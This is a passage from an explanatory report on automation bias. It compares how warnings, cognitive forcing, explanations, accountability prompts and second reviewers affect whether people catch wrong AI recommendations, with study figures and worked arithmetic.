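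The comparison between cadets and the public may be only weak evidence that people can resist bad advice without rejecting more good advice. The researchers classified 44% of the cadets' responses and 45% of the public's as "algorithm aversion", meaning a failure to follow correct advice. But the number of responses they analysed is about what one would expect if they had included every easier picture with AI advice, even when the person already agreed with the AI. If so, many of these "averse" people had been right from the start and had no reason to change their answer, and the figures would be a poor measure of how often either group rejected good advice.

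### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people soon after a warning or training. Vicente and Matute's online participants finished the whole task, including the part without AI, in about 14 minutes. Some of the warning's effect may have worn off even in that time. In the third experiment, errors increased from one block to the next among people with the AI, including those who had read the general warning. In the first, however, students who had read "20% wrong" made about as many errors in the later block of misleading samples as in the earlier one.

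A long run of correct answers may weaken a warning further. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The testers in Anthropic's coding study also caught fewer dangerous commands after approving many safe ones. Kupfer and colleagues recommend reminding staff about possible errors regularly instead of once, but their experiment did not test repeated reminders. In Skitka's experiment, the word "Verify" appeared with every message and still had no effect.

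How long a warning's effect lasts matters most for reliable systems, whose errors are far apart. A clerk who reviews 50 recommendations a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 will encounter an error about once every 20 working days. A warning would help only if the clerk still acted on it after about a month of correct recommendations.

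## Whether changing the procedure works better than awareness

A clerk can forget a warning, but has nothing to remember if the software hides its answer until the clerk has entered their own. Researchers have tried several measures that change the task or its setting: making people decide first, showing them the machine's reasons, holding them accountable and adding a second person.

Any of these might help people tell good advice from bad, which researchers call discrimination, or might only make them accept less advice of every kind. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and reviewers accept 90% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. If a new procedure cuts their acceptance of wrong recommendations to 40%, they will catch 20 more errors per 1,000 recommendations. If they still accept 88% of the right ones, they will reject only 18 more of those, and they have become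 better at discriminating. If they accept only 75%, they will reject 135 more, and they have mostly become more cautious.

### A traffic light for physicians

In June 2026 Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The team had earlier found that wrong advice misled physicians despite a 20-hour course. Each physician in the new trial assessed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

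The comparison group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a "nudge" that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown with a coloured light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

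Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average covers all six patients, so it doesn't separate the effects for right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. If it instead made physicians doubt sound advice and lowered their scores by four points in those cases, it raised scores by about 19 points when the advice was wrong.

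The difference would matter in a clinic, where serious errors are unlikely to appear in as many as half of the recommendations. If they appeared in 10%, a nudge that did no harm with sound advice would raise average scores by about 1.5 points, while one that reduced scores with sound advice by four points would lower the average by about 1.7. The overall result can't show whether the nudge helped physicians tell sound advice from faulty advice or mainly made them more cautious.

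The trial is also a poor test of procedure against awareness, because the nudge changed what physicians knew but didn't require them to do anything differently. The light's advantage over a general warning is that it indicates which recommendations may need checking. Physicians who heed it may be deferring to three models instead of one, which is sensible if the light is accurate. But other models may be better at detecting planted errors than ChatGPT's own mistakes, some of which they may share.

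### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing changes the task by making people think before they see the machine's answer. Without a view of their own, they have nothing to compare the answer with and can miss a mistake. If they have thought about the question first, they may notice that the answer differs from theirs and look at the evidence again.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of how confident it was. Others had one of three forcing designs:

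- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They made a decision, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
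|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs reduced commission errors by a quarter but barely changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that people who got the advice immediately accepted about 72% of its right answers, and people with forcing designs about 67%. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice therefore grew from about 8 percentage points to 19. Forcing designs seem to have made people better at telling right advice from wrong and somewhat more cautious about accepting advice at all.

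Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. At these rates, forcing would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Even in this experiment, everyone would have done better by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient.

Participants tended to like the most effective designs least. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with immediate advice, 3.62 with forcing and 3.13 with no AI. Their accuracy when the AI was wrong followed the opposite order. The difference between immediate advice and forcing was not significant, but liking and trust were both negatively correlated with accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong. An organisation that lets staff choose their own software may therefore end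 up with the design that helps them catch the fewest errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among these people. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase. But both groups improved by a similar amount at identifying the ingredient.

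### Later tests of cognitive forcing

According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* had nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnose skin conditions with an AI tool. Participants deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Even physicians did, and they deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

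Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse, possibly because people who have to answer first may enter a careless guess to get to the machine's answer. Even a considered first answer does not fully protect against deference, since the analysts who had already stated a view often switched to their agent's.

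Another form of forcing shows people only part of the machine's reasoning, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar, and found that partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial solutions protected people less than the complete solution did, though more than no explanation. If the complete solution is easier to check, withholding some of it may remove the evidence people need.

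### When explanations help

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases supporting the answer.

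For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law questions, they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer but no better at telling whether it was right, so people's accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

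This is likely to happen when an explanation argues for one answer. For example, software that wrongly calls a negative review positive can highlight a kind phrase in it. Bansal and colleagues tried to correct this by also showing the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions but were no more accurate overall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If so, explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task alone. They asked 340 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path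 went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest ones it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. In an unplanned analysis, it also increased overall accuracy there. This suggests that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because indiscriminately rejecting advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time would probably have lowered accuracy. Another 170 people read the same kind of path as a list of directions ("left, left, up"). They accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation, presumably because tracing the directions took almost as much work as solving the maze.

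Explanations had an unusual advantage in these mazes, because every mistake was visible as a line through a wall. A chatbot's mistaken argument may contain nothing so obvious. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. According to Lumbroso's summary of the same research in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), explanations otherwise increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and sources people could check also helped them tell the two apart. However, sources can help only people who open them, and few users of Google's AI summaries do.

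In the skin study, explanations from a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI. If these are percentage points, explanations would help the public overall only if the AI were right more than about 62% of the time. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. They could compare the explanation with their own knowledge, while members of the public had little else to judge it by.

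The format of a model's answer also matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists performed best at diagnosis, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because radiologists can compare each step with the scan, whereas a list gives them less to check. The results are evidence against a general rule that chatbots should hide their reasoning, at least from experts.

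### What people are accountable for

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify some aspect of their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for other parts of the task, such as following the moving target, did not show this improvement. A reviewer who has to answer for the number of cases closed each day may likewise pay less attention to whether the machine is right.

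Where accountability worked, it probably helped students tell correct instructions from wrong ones, because those who checked the instruments could see the errors. But making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in the team's 1998 study. Pilots may already feel responsible for a flight, so telling them they are accountable may add little.

Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested accountability with 96 physicians in four groups of 24. The physicians diagnosed ten fictional patients, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise any diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

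| Who was responsible | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers equally | 49.6% |
| Prompts about responsibility when the physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Making physicians fully responsible did not improve their accuracy, but prompts at the point of disagreement raised it by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians who received the prompts both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those who had no statement about responsibility, so the prompts did not work by making them resist the AI. If the AI was usually right, they may have benefited simply from accepting more of its advice.

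That explanation is incomplete, because physicians with equal responsibility also revised their diagnoses more often but had the lowest accuracy. The prompts may have helped physicians choose which advice to accept, but Liu and Wu did not report results separately for right and wrong advice. Chance could also explain some of the differences, since each group had only 24 physicians.

### A second person

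In the experiment that taught students about automation bias, Skitka's team also tested whether working in pairs helped. Pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions about as often as students who worked alone. A 2001 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that the bias persisted in professional two-person aircrews. Some crews, like the solo pilots studied earlier, remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared.

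The pairs did not discriminate better and were not more cautious overall. Perhaps each person expected the other to check, or both trusted the same message. In either case, the second person added little because the two were not independent. Separate checks, which the EU AI Act requires for some matches, may work better than asking two people to share a screen.

### Comparing procedure with awareness

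The closest thing to a direct comparison is Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They asked 400 people to answer two difficult questions from the law school test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. Some people saw the advice alone. For the others, the researchers did one of three things:

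- They added a disclaimer that told people to verify the information.
- They highlighted words that the model had been unsure about.
- They removed the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning.

The disclaimer is an awareness measure, and removing the answer is a form of cognitive forcing. On the law questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved how well people discriminated between good and bad advice. This was measured by dividing the rate at which they followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. That ratio can improve just because people become more cautious. For example, someone who follows 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice scores 1.33, but would score 1.5 if both figures fell by 20 points. But caution doesn't explain the disclaimer's effect, because people who saw it followed more good advice as well as less bad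 advice.

Highlighting and removing the answer made people follow less of the bad advice on the law questions, but they also tended to follow less of the good advice. None of the measures improved discrimination on the jars task, and none significantly improved accuracy on either task. People also took significantly longer when the answer was removed.

The disclaimer's benefit slightly favours awareness, but it appeared on only two questions and was one of many effects that the researchers tested. All participants answered before seeing the advice, which is itself a forcing procedure, so the experiment can't show how a disclaimer compares with deciding first.

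The comparison is clearer for software. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models that looked for security flaws in code using notes from another program, some of them false. Telling the models to be suspicious of the notes did not reliably help. When the researchers made one model check each note in a separate step and then showed it which notes had failed, its accuracy rose by 12 points in cases where the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. People may respond differently, since they get tired and can skip steps.

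For people, the question has only an indirect answer. The table compares how often people made commission or similar errors with and without each measure.

| Measure | Without | With | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching students about automation bias (Skitka's team) | 64% | 43% | 33% |
| General warning that AI makes mistakes (Vicente and Matute, two experiments combined) | 32% | 24% | 25% |
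| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% | 48% | 25% |

These figures provide no evidence that changing the procedure works better than awareness. They come from different tasks, and differences in how hard it was to check could easily hide an advantage for either approach. The aircrew study also found no benefit from training professionals about the bias, so the students' result may overstate what awareness can do.

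Over months of work, procedures could still have an advantage because they apply to every case whether or not anyone remembers the reason for them. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people start clicking through the extra step. The step also takes more time than a warning. A 30-second wait before each of 50 recommendations adds 25 minutes to a reviewer's day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, but that requires predicting which cases those are.
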